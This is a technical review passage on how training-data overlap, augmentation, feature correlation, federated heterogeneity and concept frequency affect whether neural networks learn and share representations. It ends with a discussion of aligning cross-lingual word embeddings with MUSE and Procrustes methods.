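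In a larger experiment, removing all shared examples made almost no difference to the agreement between models. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, trained image models on chest radiographs from two groups of patients, with no patient in both. They used contrastive training, which pulls together the vectors of two altered copies of the same image and pushes apart those of different images. They measured the overlap between the models' ten nearest neighbours on 2,500 radiographs of other patients. Models trained on the same patients with different seeds shared 59.4% of neighbours, and models that also differed in their patients shared 59.0%. Chance overlap is 0.4%, so models trained on different patients kept about 99% of the above-chance agreement.

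With the same seed and different patients, however, the models shared 78.0%. Two runs with the same seed and the same patients should be practically identical and share close to 100%. Changing the patients seems to reduce sharing by about 22 percentage points if the seed is fixed, but by almost nothing if it varies. An overlap experiment that gives both models in a pair the same seed will show a much larger effect of data than one that doesn't.

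Each of these comparisons used only two pairs of models. All the models started from the same pretrained network, DINOv3, which may have kept them closer together than random starting weights would have. The contrastive models still moved far from DINOv3, sharing only about 5% of neighbours with it. The result may not apply to other kinds of training. Models trained to predict diagnostic labels from the same radiographs shared only 6 to 10% of neighbours across seeds, so their agreement could not fall much further.

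Two models can also differ because they saw the same examples in a different order. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, gave pairs of small networks identical starting weights and taught them to recognise handwritten digits. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence. Mutlu measured the remaining difference between the networks as 1 minus their CKA, averaged over two layers. In 16 of 20 pairs, the accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points, but the average difference in those pairs was still 0.139. In a separate run with five pairs, it was 0.190 after 50,000 further updates on identical data.

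The difference hardly affected accuracy when Mutlu trained a new output layer on each network's frozen representations, provided the new layer had 500 examples per digit. No control pair differed only in how the images were shuffled, so part of the gap may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, CKA was well below 1, even though a count of shared examples would put the overlap at 100%.

All these models are small by current standards. Researchers can hardly repeat the experiment with existing large models, because the developers have already chosen the training data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) notes that four families of language models, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo, were trained on overlapping collections of web pages, books and code, and that completely independent training data is unattainable at this scale.

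### Altered images

Data augmentation changes the distribution that a model learns from. During training, a program randomly alters the images, for example by cropping them or adding noise, and researchers can raise the strength in small steps. He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different kinds and strengths of augmentation. They compared the models' responses to 10,000 unaltered test images, using the distance

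$$\rho(A,B) = \arccos\left(\max_{O}\ \mathrm{tr}\left(Z_B^\top Z_A O\right)\right)$$

Here the rows of Z_A and Z_B are the two models' vectors, centred and scaled to the same overall size, and O can be any rotation or reflection. The distance is an angle, which is zero if one model's points can be rotated or reflected to coincide with the other's.

The representations lay along a smooth path in order of noise level. The order was regular enough that a linear regression fitted only to other networks could predict how much noise a network had been trained with. When He and colleagues skipped the rotation and compared raw coordinates, the order disappeared, even though the networks had the same seed.

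They also compared these shifts with the effect of changing the seed, this time using augmentation that added noise to square patches of the images. With weak noise, a network ended up about as far from its counterpart without augmentation as two networks with different seeds were from each other. Augmentation moved it clearly further only when the noise level reached about 0.2. This suggests that even a slight change in the data can alter the course of training and reduce agreement as much as a new seed does, and that agreement then declines smoothly as the change grows. In contrast, radiograph models with the same seed stayed closer together despite being trained on different patients, possibly because they shared a pretrained starting point.

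The direction of the change mattered as well as its size. The paths for different kinds of augmentation left the starting point at angles of roughly 60 to 81 degrees to each other. Two datasets can therefore be equally far from the original and still produce different models, so the strength of augmentation alone doesn't determine how much two models will disagree. Augmentation also doesn't change the labels, so a noisy photograph of a truck is still labeled as a truck.

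### Shared classes and shared tasks

When Li and colleagues varied the number of shared classes instead, agreement again generally rose with overlap. They found the same trend when they varied the number of corpora shared by language models, each trained on up to three corpora from a set that included stories, computer code and textbooks. The exceptions were the classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which agreed less on familiar kinds of images as they shared more classes.

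Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to the spread of the representations. They drew two-dimensional t-SNE plots of CIFAR-100 models and found that the points covered a range of about ±95 at 80% overlap, but only ±50 at 20%. They argue that the wider spread makes the absolute differences larger and so lowers CKA. This explanation is doubtful, because rescaling a model's vectors doesn't change CKA. t-SNE also doesn't preserve distances, so the width of a plot is a poor measure of the spread of the original vectors.

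A change in the test images may be a better explanation. The plots show images from the classes that both models had learned, and there are four times as many of these classes at 80% overlap as at 20%. If the CKA scores came from the same images, the test became harder as overlap rose. Two tight clusters can be arranged in only one way, apart from the distance between them, so any two good classifiers would score near 1 on two classes. With 80 classes there are many possible arrangements, so the models can differ more. This can't fully explain the result, since CIFAR-10 showed the usual rise, but it is a reason to keep the test set fixed when overlap varies.

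CKA also rose with task overlap on the relabelled images of coloured shapes and digits, where only the labels differ. But that experiment has three levels of overlap (0, 0.5 and 1), which are too few to tell a steady rise from a sudden jump.

It also has a confound. The number of attributes in each label rises from one at the lowest level to three at the highest, so the tasks become more demanding as well as more alike. The added difficulty alone could make the models more similar.

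*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) provides evidence that models trained on different tasks can still form similar representations. Park trained small Transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, each identified only by a code number. There were seven tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, or the area of a triangle. Every task depended on the cities' coordinates, which the models never saw. Park then compared models that had no task in common. The average similarity of their representations, measured by CKA, was lowest when each model had learned one task, and rose to about 0.85 in the later layers when each had learned two or three.

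Agreement rose substantially in this experiment even though task overlap was zero throughout, probably because fewer internal arrangements of the cities work for several tasks at once than for one. Learning more tasks also reduced the differences between seeds. Models can therefore agree closely without sharing any tasks, as long as their tasks depend on the same underlying facts. Park didn't test models of two different worlds, which would lack these shared facts.

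To compare the kinds of overlap, Li and colleagues calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(\text{overlap};\text{CKA}) = H(\text{overlap}) - H(\text{overlap}\mid\text{CKA})$$

H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for latents. The result was 0.360 for shared examples, 0.566 for shared tasks with the same images, and 0.747 when both classes and examples overlapped. Li and colleagues conclude that the combination has the strongest effect.

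The mutual information figures are weaker evidence than they look. Mutual information measures how closely CKA tracks overlap, so a small but very regular rise can score higher than a large, noisy one. It also doesn't distinguish a rise from a fall, so the reversed trends on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet would add to the score too. Its maximum is the entropy of the overlap, H(overlap), which depends on how many levels of overlap there are and how often each occurs. Comparing slopes on the same test data would be more informative.

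One experiment found distinct groups, whereas the others found a gradual change. Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, studied recurrent networks, which process an input over time and feed their activity back into themselves. The networks received two signals and, after a delay, had to choose the stronger or the weaker one. Some learned only the full task, while others first learned one or more of its three component tasks. Guilhot and colleagues trained 72 networks on each training schedule and expressed the overlap between two schedules as a percentage of tasks. For example, a schedule of component A followed by the full task overlapped by 50% with a schedule of only the full task.

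The main measure, dynamical similarity analysis, compares the rules by which activity changes from one moment to the next. It distinguished full, partial and no overlap, but within the partial group, agreement did not increase with overlap. CKA and a measure based on the Procrustes problem gave similar results. The main measure may have been too insensitive to detect an increase, but in a test on simulated signals it had responded almost linearly to three steps of increasing similarity.

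A plateau with a drop at each end would differ from the straight lines of Li and colleagues. But three component tasks allow only a few levels of partial overlap. In many of the networks, Guilhot and colleagues also froze all the weights except the input weights before teaching the full task, so the groups differed in more than their tasks. They call the analysis exploratory and say it needs confirmation.

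### Correlated features

Two datasets can contain the same objects and labels but differ in which properties occur together. For example, most triangles might be red in one dataset but come in every colour in the other. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, varied this kind of correlation in artificial images that each had a shape, a texture and a colour. They trained a network to name one property, such as the shape, while a second property matched it with a probability between 0.1 (no correlation) and 0.9. They then tested how accurately a linear classifier could identify each property from the network's layers.

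The matching probability made little difference until the correlation was high. The trained network represented the property it had to name more clearly than an untrained network did. It usually represented the second property less clearly, by roughly the same amount at each probability. The second property became slightly easier to read than in an untrained network only at a probability of 0.9.

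At a probability of 1, colour and shape predict the label equally well, so either one is enough. The network consistently relied on colour. The linear classifier could decode colour almost perfectly but shape much less well, and in some layers of AlexNet, an older image classifier, shape was harder to decode than before training. But at 0.9, a network trained to name shapes still represented shape clearly. The network switches from relying on shape to relying on colour somewhere between 0.9 and 1.

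This is the best candidate for an abrupt loss in these experiments. Suppose one team's images contain a few green triangles and another team's contain none. The datasets share almost all their examples, but one model may have to learn shapes while the other can rely on colours alone. Hermann and Lampinen didn't test any values between 0.9 and 1, so the change may be gradual within that interval.

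A second experiment covered more of the equivalent range. Each input was a string of 32 binary digits containing an easy clue to the label, which a single linear layer can detect, and a difficult one, which needs several layers. The difficult clue was right 90% of the time, and the researchers varied the reliability of the easy one from 50 to 100%. As the easy clue became more reliable, the networks relied more on it and less on the difficult one. At 80%, they already relied more on the easy clue, although it was still less reliable than the difficult one. Two models could therefore rely on different clues even if the same clue is more reliable in both training sets.

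Training on different labels also made models much less similar. Hermann and Lampinen compared two models by correlating their pairwise distances between images, a method similar to CKA. Models trained to name different properties of the images were less similar to each other than either was to an untrained network. The correlation between models trained on the same task was 0.62 for two that named shapes and 0.41 for two that named textures, so each task needs its own baseline.

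### Clients with unlike data

Some of the earliest measurements of diverging models come from federated learning, in which many devices, called clients, train copies of one model on their own data. A server averages the copies' weights and sends the result back to the clients, and the cycle repeats. Engineers had a practical reason to study divergence because the method has to work even when the clients' data differ.

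Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, divided three datasets among ten clients, giving each client a different mix of classes. They measured the difference between a client's mix and the overall mix as

$$\mathrm{EMD} = \sum_i \left| p_{\text{client}}(i) - p_{\text{all}}(i) \right|$$

where p(i) is the share of class i. They call this the earth mover's distance. With ten equally common classes, it runs from 0, when every client has the same mix, to 1.8, when each client has only one class. The averaged model reached these accuracies:

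| Earth mover's distance | CIFAR-10 | Spoken keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| 0.36 | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| 0.72 | 80.2% | 84.1% |
| 1.08 | 78.2% | 83.3% |
| 1.44 | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| 1.62 | 69.1% | 75.7% |
| 1.764 | 54.4% | 58.3% |
| 1.8 | 44.0% | 44.8% |

How sharply accuracy appears to fall depends on the scale, though Zhao and colleagues describe a sharp fall beyond a certain threshold. An EMD above 1.6 is possible only if one class dominates a client's data, and that class's share is then EMD/2 + 0.1. At 1.8, the client has no examples of other classes. At 1.764, other classes make up 1.8% of its data, and at 1.62 they make up 9%. On CIFAR-10, going from none to 1.8% raises accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and going from 1.8% to 9% raises it by another 15. When accuracy is plotted against the share of other classes on a logarithmic scale, the sharp fall becomes a fairly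 steady slope. A small amount of overlap improves accuracy a lot, but these results don't establish a threshold.

These experiments also test how useful an averaged network is, which isn't the same as testing whether the networks share meaning. Averaging combines the networks weight by weight, so it can fail even if a rotation would align their representations. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave all the clients the same starting weights.

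In *No Fear of Heterogeneity*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and used CKA to measure how similar the clients' representations were at each layer. Clients with different data had less similar representations at every layer than clients with similar data. Similarity was lower in deeper layers and lowest in the final one, which turns the representation into class scores.

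Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found the largest changes in the first convolutional layer and the last layer. They compared the weights after one round of averaging with those of a model trained on all the data in one place, whereas Luo and colleagues measured the similarity between clients' representations after 100 rounds. A layer's weights can change considerably without much effect on the relations between its outputs, so the early layers may well keep their shared structure even as their weights drift.

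The last layer accounts for part of the lost accuracy. Luo and colleagues retrained only that layer of the averaged network, using data from all the clients. When the data were very uneven across clients, this raised accuracy from 58.6% to 64.7%, so the earlier layers still contained useful information that the original last layer used poorly.

Differences in training data may not be the only reason deep layers agree less than early ones. *Internal Cross-layer Gradients for Extending Homogeneity to Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (2023) reports the same decline with depth in residual networks and vision transformers, in a study that included both clients with similar data and clients with different data. Federated clients also return to a common set of weights after every round, which limits how far they can drift apart. Models trained separately from start to finish have no such correction,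 and their early layers may agree less than those of federated clients.

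## How a concept's share of the training data decides whether it is learned

Agreement between two models usually falls gradually as their training datasets share fewer examples, but a single concept can disappear much more suddenly. When a network lacks the capacity to learn every concept in its data, a small change in how often a concept appears can determine whether the network represents it at all.

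### One hidden unit and two directions

The simplest case is a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it using only multiplication and addition. It learns the directions in which the data vary most (Kunin, 2019, *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*). If each input consists of two uncorrelated numbers and the network has one hidden unit, it can keep only one direction.

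In model A's training data, x₁ has a variance of 1.01 and x₂ a variance of 0.99. In model B's data, these variances are swapped. So A keeps x₁ and B keeps x₂. Their representations are perpendicular, and the CKA between them is 0. But the datasets are almost identical. If both are normally distributed, the KL divergence between them is about 0.0002. The choice of variable also has little effect on each model's error. A's average squared error is 0.99, and it would be 1.01 if A kept x₂ instead.

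If we gradually shift variance from x₁ to x₂, the representation stays the same until the variances are equal, and then turns by 90 degrees at once. This can happen only near a tie. In *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014) prove a limit on the angle θ by which the top direction can turn:

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{2\lVert\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\rVert}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}$$

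The numerator is twice the largest change in variance along any direction, and the denominator is the original gap between the two largest variances. In the example, the change and the gap are both 0.02, so the limit is 2, which is too large to rule out any angle. If the two largest variances had been 2 and 1, the same change could have turned the direction by at most 2.3 degrees.

The jump also depends on x₁ and x₂ being uncorrelated. If their covariance is 0.01, the direction turns smoothly, and by only 45 degrees over the same range. With a second hidden unit, both models would keep both numbers, and an invertible linear map would convert one model's representation exactly into the other's. In a network with a hundred hidden units, such a swap would affect one direction in a hundred.

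### When a network can store concepts on top of each other

A nonlinear network can also store several concepts in the same space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using artificial data in which each input x is a list of n numbers called features. A feature stands for some property of the input, such as whether a photograph contains a floppy ear. It is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m hidden units, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

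$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b), \qquad L = \sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a weight that the researchers set. Column i of W is the direction in which the network stores feature i. The column's length is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't.

Without the ReLU, a network with m hidden units stores the m most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it can store more than m features by letting their directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. Overlapping features interfere when they are active together, so superposition works best when features are rarely active. With five features and two hidden units, a network whose features are always active stores only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature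 is zero 80% of the time, the network stores four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five in a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes by training networks with two features and one hidden unit. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often both features were active. The network can drop either feature, or store both in opposite directions so that the hidden unit equals x₁ − x₂.

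We can estimate the boundaries between these outcomes by hand. Let p be the probability that a feature is active and I the second feature's importance, and set the bias b to zero in the overlapping arrangement to keep things simple. The average losses are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{drop the second:}\quad & I\left(\tfrac{p}{3}-\tfrac{p^2}{4}\right)\\
\text{drop the first:}\quad & \tfrac{p}{3}-\tfrac{p^2}{4}\\
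\text{overlap:}\quad & \tfrac{p^2}{6}(1+I)
\end{aligned}$$

Dropping a feature adds a loss equal to its variance times its importance, because the best the network can do is output the feature's average. If two features share the hidden unit, errors occur only when both are active, which happens with probability p² if each is independently active with probability p. Let I be the second feature's importance relative to the first. At p = 0.4, the best choice is to drop the second feature if I is below 0.4, share the unit if I is between 0.4 and 2.5, and drop the first feature if I is above 2.5. If both features are always active, sharing is never worthwhile.

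At each boundary, two arrangements have the same loss, so the lowest achievable loss changes slope without jumping, but the weights jump. Suppose one network trains with I = 0.39 and another with I = 0.41. Their losses are almost equal, at 0.036 and 0.038, but the first network's hidden unit represents x₁ and the second's represents x₁ − x₂, so the CKA between them is only 0.5. Elhage and colleagues found such sharp boundaries both in calculations and in trained networks.

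Both features were always equally common in this experiment, so it doesn't isolate the effect of making one concept rarer. Ordinary training also has no importance weights. The closest equivalent is how much learning a concept improves the model's predictions overall, which depends partly on how often the concept appears. Elhage and colleagues write that it's "very unclear what to generalize to real networks."

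Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied a much larger version in *Emergent phases of superposition*, with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time. In narrow networks, the features split into a group whose directions had substantial length and a group whose directions had almost zero length, even though all were equally common. As the network widened, the share of features represented rose continuously to 100%. When some features were more common than others, the network tended to represent the more common ones first.

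When networks learn only some of a set of equally common features, two networks trained on the same data may learn different ones. The data does not favour any of these features, so the random seed presumably determines which ones each network drops. If each network keeps a random half, then on average only half of the features in one are also in the other.

### Biographies mixed into web text

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested for thresholds in language models. They generated biographies of fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. The mixing ratio, r, was the biographies' share of the training text in each run. The wording of the biographies varied during training, so a model couldn't just memorise one sentence. After training, they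 gave the model prompts such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" and checked whether it completed them correctly.

The models used the Pythia architecture and had between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. With 320,000 biographies and 32 billion tokens of training, models with 70 million parameters reached these average accuracies over three seeds:

| Mixing ratio | 10–20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
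|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

Random guessing gives 0.44%, so up to a ratio of 20% the models had learned essentially nothing about these people. Above 30%, accuracy rises fairly steadily, which looks more like a threshold where learning begins than a jump to full knowledge. The change was steeper for models with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, whose accuracy was near zero at a ratio of 30% and about 80% at 40%. There are no results for ratios in between, and the number of biographies also differed, so the comparison doesn't establish that the change gets sharper with model size.

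The sharpest change came when Gu and colleagues removed some of the biographies but kept the mixing ratio at 20%, so that each remaining person appeared more often. A 410-million-parameter model trained on all 1.28 million biographies scored 0.4%. When trained on 720,000 of them, it scored 39.8% on the full set of people, or roughly 70% on those it had seen. With 800,000 biographies, the score was only 1.2%, although each person appeared just 10% less often than with 720,000.

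Longer training didn't remove the threshold. At a ratio of 20%, the small model still scored near zero after 16 times as much training, by which point it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues also found abrupt changes in validation loss, so the pattern isn't just a result of scoring answers as right or wrong. The same pattern appeared when they replaced the biographies with simple tasks, such as calculating the slope of a line or finding the largest of 30 numbers. They couldn't repeat every experiment with several seeds because training was too expensive.

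### Competition for capacity

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as competition for limited capacity. A model can store only so much information, and the best use of each additional bit is whatever lowers the average loss most. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity M as C + AM^(−α), so each additional bit helps less than the one before. If each fact comes up with frequency p within the biographies, spending a bit on facts pays off only when

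$$r\,p > (1-r)\,A\,\alpha\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

The left side is the reduction in loss from one more bit of facts, and the right side is the reduction from one more bit of web text. Below the threshold, the best model stores no facts at all, even if it has room for every one of them. When r is small, the threshold is roughly

$$r_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{p\,M^{\alpha+1}}$$

So larger models should learn rarer facts. To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies in the training data, and found the frequency below which models of each size scored under 80% accuracy. This threshold was proportional to model size raised to the power of −1.152. The theory predicts an exponent of −1.283, based on the loss on web text. Doubling a model's size therefore lowered the threshold by a factor of 2.2, compared with the predicted 2.4.

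The theory also implies that the change happens over a range of ratios of biographies to web text. As the best model stores more facts, it has less capacity for web text, so taking away each further bit worsens its predictions of web text more. If the facts would fill a fraction q of the model's capacity, the ratio has to rise by a factor of (1 − q)^(−(α+1)) from the point where the model begins to store facts to the point where it stores them all. For q = 1%, the ratio has to rise by only 1.3%, but for q = 50%, it has to rise by a factor of 2.4.

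In the small models, accuracy rose more gradually than the theory predicts. Gu and colleagues cite earlier measurements that put a model's capacity at about two bits per parameter. If a biography holds nearly 50 bits, the 320,000 biographies would fill about a tenth of a 70-million-parameter model, and the entire rise in accuracy should occur within a 15% increase in the ratio of biographies to web text. But that ratio more than doubles between mixing ratios of 25% and 45%, and accuracy was still only 58% at 45%. The theory assumes an ideally trained model, and the small models may have needed more training. The theory seems to explain where the threshold lies better than how quickly accuracy rises.

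### Capacity or the speed of training

Dong (2026) offers a different explanation of such thresholds in *The Kinetics of Training*. On this account, a model acquires some capabilities only when several parts of a circuit, such as particular attention heads, are in place at the same time. Having most of the parts brings no benefit, and training tends to undo partial progress. The relevant data must therefore be concentrated enough for the circuit to form faster than training undoes it. Dong continued training small Pythia models on plain text mixed with passages containing repeated tokens. The capability formed in all 10 runs above a certain concentration of these passages and in none of the 12 runs below it.

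The effect of removing biographies fits both the capacity and the circuit-formation explanations, because removal makes each remaining fact more frequent. Gu and colleagues' finding that training time grew faster than exponentially as the mixing ratio fell also fits both. The relationship between threshold and model size is better evidence for the capacity explanation, because the theory predicted the exponent from separate measurements. It may also be that capacity limits how many facts a model stores, while the speed of circuit formation limits when a skill appears.

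In Dong's experiments, the longer the passages relevant to a capability were withheld, the more slowly the model learned it, and past a certain point the model never did. The validation loss kept falling smoothly throughout. If this happens more widely, two models trained on the same data in a different order could see the same number of examples of a concept and only one would learn it.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which the composition of the training data determined which phases of learning a model went through, and when. The same phases appeared in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) examines what models learn when they continue training on new documents. How often an entity had appeared in the original training data was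 the best predictor of whether a model learned updated facts about it. Some rare entities were never learned by any model, but models often forgot the new facts about common ones too.

### Frequency and the geometry of facts

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how models represent facts, rather than whether they recall them, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. For relations such as a country and its capital, they tested whether one linear map could convert the model's vector for the first item into its vector for the second. They judged each map by how often an edit based on it changed the model's answer to the intended one.

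The maps worked better for relations whose pairs appeared together more often, with a correlation of 0.82. Scores were consistently above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in the training data for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. The counts for OLMo held at different stages of training. These counts depend on the chosen cut-off of 0.9, so they don't show that the representations form abruptly. The study is also correlational, and common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways.

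A model can also recall facts that a linear map captures poorly. When given a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, although stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. The linear map for this relation scored just 44%. A model may therefore be able to use a rare concept even if the concept lacks the simple structure that would make it easy to match with another model's.

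### How many steps add up to a smooth line

Abrupt losses of single concepts can still average out to a smooth decline. Whether they do depends on how the concepts' frequencies are distributed.

Suppose a medical domain contains 1,000 concepts, and a model learns a concept only if it appears at least 1,000 times. In the original training set, the k-th most common concept appears 1,000,000/k times. If the domain's training data shrinks to a fraction s of its original size, the k-th concept appears 1,000,000s/k times, so the model learns every concept up to k = 1,000s. For comparison, suppose another domain also has 1,000 concepts, but each appears 2,000 times in the original data.

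| Size of the domain relative to the original | Concepts learned, unequal frequencies | Concepts learned, equal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 75% | 750 | 1,000 |
| 51% | 510 | 1,000 |
| 49% | 490 | 0 |
| 25% | 250 | 0 |

Every concept in both domains is either learned or not. When concepts have unequal frequencies, they disappear one at a time and the total falls in a straight line, whereas concepts with equal frequencies all disappear together just below 50%. The biographies used by Gu and colleagues resemble the equal-frequency domain, because every person appears equally often in the same format. Gu and colleagues expect the threshold to be less visible in mixed material such as Wikipedia, but still to apply to individual facts.

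Michaud and colleagues derive a more general version, in which the frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to k^(−(α+1)). If each skill needs a fixed number of examples, the number of skills learned from D examples grows smoothly, as D^(1/(α+1)). On a toy dataset of 500 tasks with unequal frequencies, they found that individual tasks were learned suddenly, as expected, while the average loss fell smoothly. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) similarly proves that in two-layer networks, abrupt learning of individual components adds up to a smooth fall in total error.

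Current language models show something like the smooth average. For *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For 16 models of known size, an S-shaped curve in the logarithms of model size and topic frequency explained 60% of the variation in the quality of the references. In the theory behind the curve, each concept has its own recall threshold, but Smith and colleagues say the data don't rule out other explanations.

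Models may learn real concepts in parts rather than all at once. Michaud and colleagues examined how language models of different sizes predict individual tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting these tokens depends on many separate skills. A broad concept such as "cat" might likewise fade gradually because it consists of many smaller pieces, each with its own threshold.

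### From one model to two

Gu and colleagues measured what a single model had learned, and Merullo and colleagues scored each model separately. Neither team measured how closely two models agreed, so predicting a loss of shared meaning from their results requires a further inference.

In the medical example, a model trained on the full domain would have 1,000 concepts, and one trained on half of it would have 500 of them. Shared knowledge would decline gradually even though each concept disappeared abruptly. But failing to recall a fact doesn't by itself show that two models' representations differ, because a model that never learned a person's birthplace still produces a vector for that person's name and might place it close to the same neighbours as another model does.

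CKA may hardly change when a rare concept disappears, because it mostly reflects the directions of greatest variance. The loss could still show up in that concept's nearest neighbours.

Losing one concept can change how a model represents others. In the toy network with five features, neighbouring directions in the pentagon have a cosine of 0.31. When the network stores only four features, as opposite pairs, the cosine between any two is 0 or −1. A model that drops one feature therefore arranges the remaining four differently, and no rotation can align them with the same four in a model that keeps all five. Agreement between the models could then fall by more than the number of missing concepts suggests. It is unclear whether this happens in large networks, which have far more dimensions.

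Thresholds can also cause two models trained on the same data to learn different things. Gu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same mixtures, and the smaller ones learned almost none of the biographies while larger ones learned most of them. An experiment on data divergence therefore needs models of equal size.

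## Word embeddings across languages and subject areas

Before large language models, most language software gave each word one fixed vector, called a word embedding. Programs such as word2vec and fastText learn these vectors by training a small model to predict which words appear near each other. Running such a program separately on English and Spanish text produces two vector spaces, and researchers can test whether they agree by using the thousands of known translations in a bilingual dictionary.

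Researchers compared hundreds of such pairs between about 2013 and 2023. This work has mostly stopped, because transformers produce vectors that change with context, and a multilingual language model learns all its languages in one network. But the old experiments still provide some of the clearest cases in which two spaces share a structure but searches fail to find it. Newer methods such as vec2vec address the same problem for modern text encoders.

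### Finding the map

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues used a dictionary of several thousand word pairs to fit a linear map from one language's embeddings to another's. Later researchers allowed only rotations and reflections, which let them compute the best map directly with the Procrustes formula. Both methods translate a word by applying the map to its vector and finding the word in the other language with the nearest vector.

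This can work only if the two spaces have nearly the same shape, which researchers call approximate isomorphism. The usual argument for it, which Søgaard and colleagues quote from Miceli Barone, is that people use different languages to convey similar information in similar contexts. For example, "dog" appears near "bark" and "leash" in English, and "perro" appears near "ladrar" and "correa" in Spanish.

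If the shapes match well enough, a program might find the map without anchors. MUSE, an influential method that Conneau and colleagues published in 2018, starts with adversarial training. A classifier learns to distinguish mapped English vectors from real Spanish ones, while the map is trained to make that harder. If this works, the English cloud ends up on top of the Spanish one, with "dog" somewhere near "perro".

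The result is rough, so MUSE then refines it. The program picks out frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours, treats them as a small dictionary, and solves the Procrustes problem using those pairs as anchors. It then uses the new map to build a new dictionary and repeats the process. Each round improves the map if enough of the initial pairs are right, but if nearly all of them are wrong, the program keeps fitting the map to wrong pairs. This feedback alone makes intermediate scores less likely, though the mathematics of matching gives a more general reason for such all-or-nothing results.

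A further problem is that in spaces with many dimensions, a few vectors are the nearest neighbours of a great many others. These vectors are called hubs, and without a correction the program might translate hundreds of English words as the same Spanish one. MUSE therefore replaces cosine similarity with a score called cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS):

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(x,y) = 2\cos(x,y) - r_T(x) - r_S(y)$$

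Here x is a mapped source vector, y is a target vector, and r_T(x) is the average cosine between x and its ten nearest neighbours in the target language. Likewise, r_S(y) is the average cosine between y and its ten nearest neighbours among the mapped source words. Suppose the mapped "dog" has a cosine of 0.60 with "perro" and 0.62 with the hub "cosa" (thing). If r_T is 0.50 for "dog" and r_S is 0.45 for "perro" but 0.60 for "cosa", the scores are 0.25 for "perro" and 0.14 for "cosa", which makes "perro" the better match.

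### Where the search without anchors fails

Conneau and colleagues had reported good results, mostly for English paired with large and fairly similar languages. Søgaard and colleagues tried MUSE on a wider range, with 300-dimensional fastText vectors that they trained on Wikipedia. For comparison, they skipped the adversarial start and began the refinement with words that have the same spelling in both languages, such as names and numbers. These were the top-1 accuracies:

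| Languages | No anchors | Identical words as anchors |
|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.89% | 82.62% |
| English–Polish | 46.83% | 52.63% |
| English–Hungarian | 45.06% | 46.56% |
| English–Turkish | 32.71% | 39.22% |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.62% | 24.35% |
| English–Finnish | 0.09% | 28.01% |
| English–Greek | 0.07% | 42.96% |
| English–Estonian | 0.00% | 31.45% |

With anchors, accuracy ranges from 24 to 83%. Without them, it is about the same for five language pairs but almost zero for the other three. A Finnish corpus of 1.7 billion words still gave 0%, so a shortage of Finnish text doesn't explain these failures. Finnish can be aligned without anchors, though, since it worked with Estonian.

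The anchored score doesn't predict which searches will fail, either. English and Greek align better than English and Turkish when the program has anchors, but only the Turkish search succeeds without them. So the difficulty of finding the best available map depends at least partly on something other than the map's quality.

When the search fails, it fails for every kind of word. In the English–Hungarian dictionary, accuracy was 27% for nouns and 53% for adjectives, and it also varied with word frequency. For English–Finnish, it was zero for every part of speech and frequency band, as one would expect if all the words depend on a single map.

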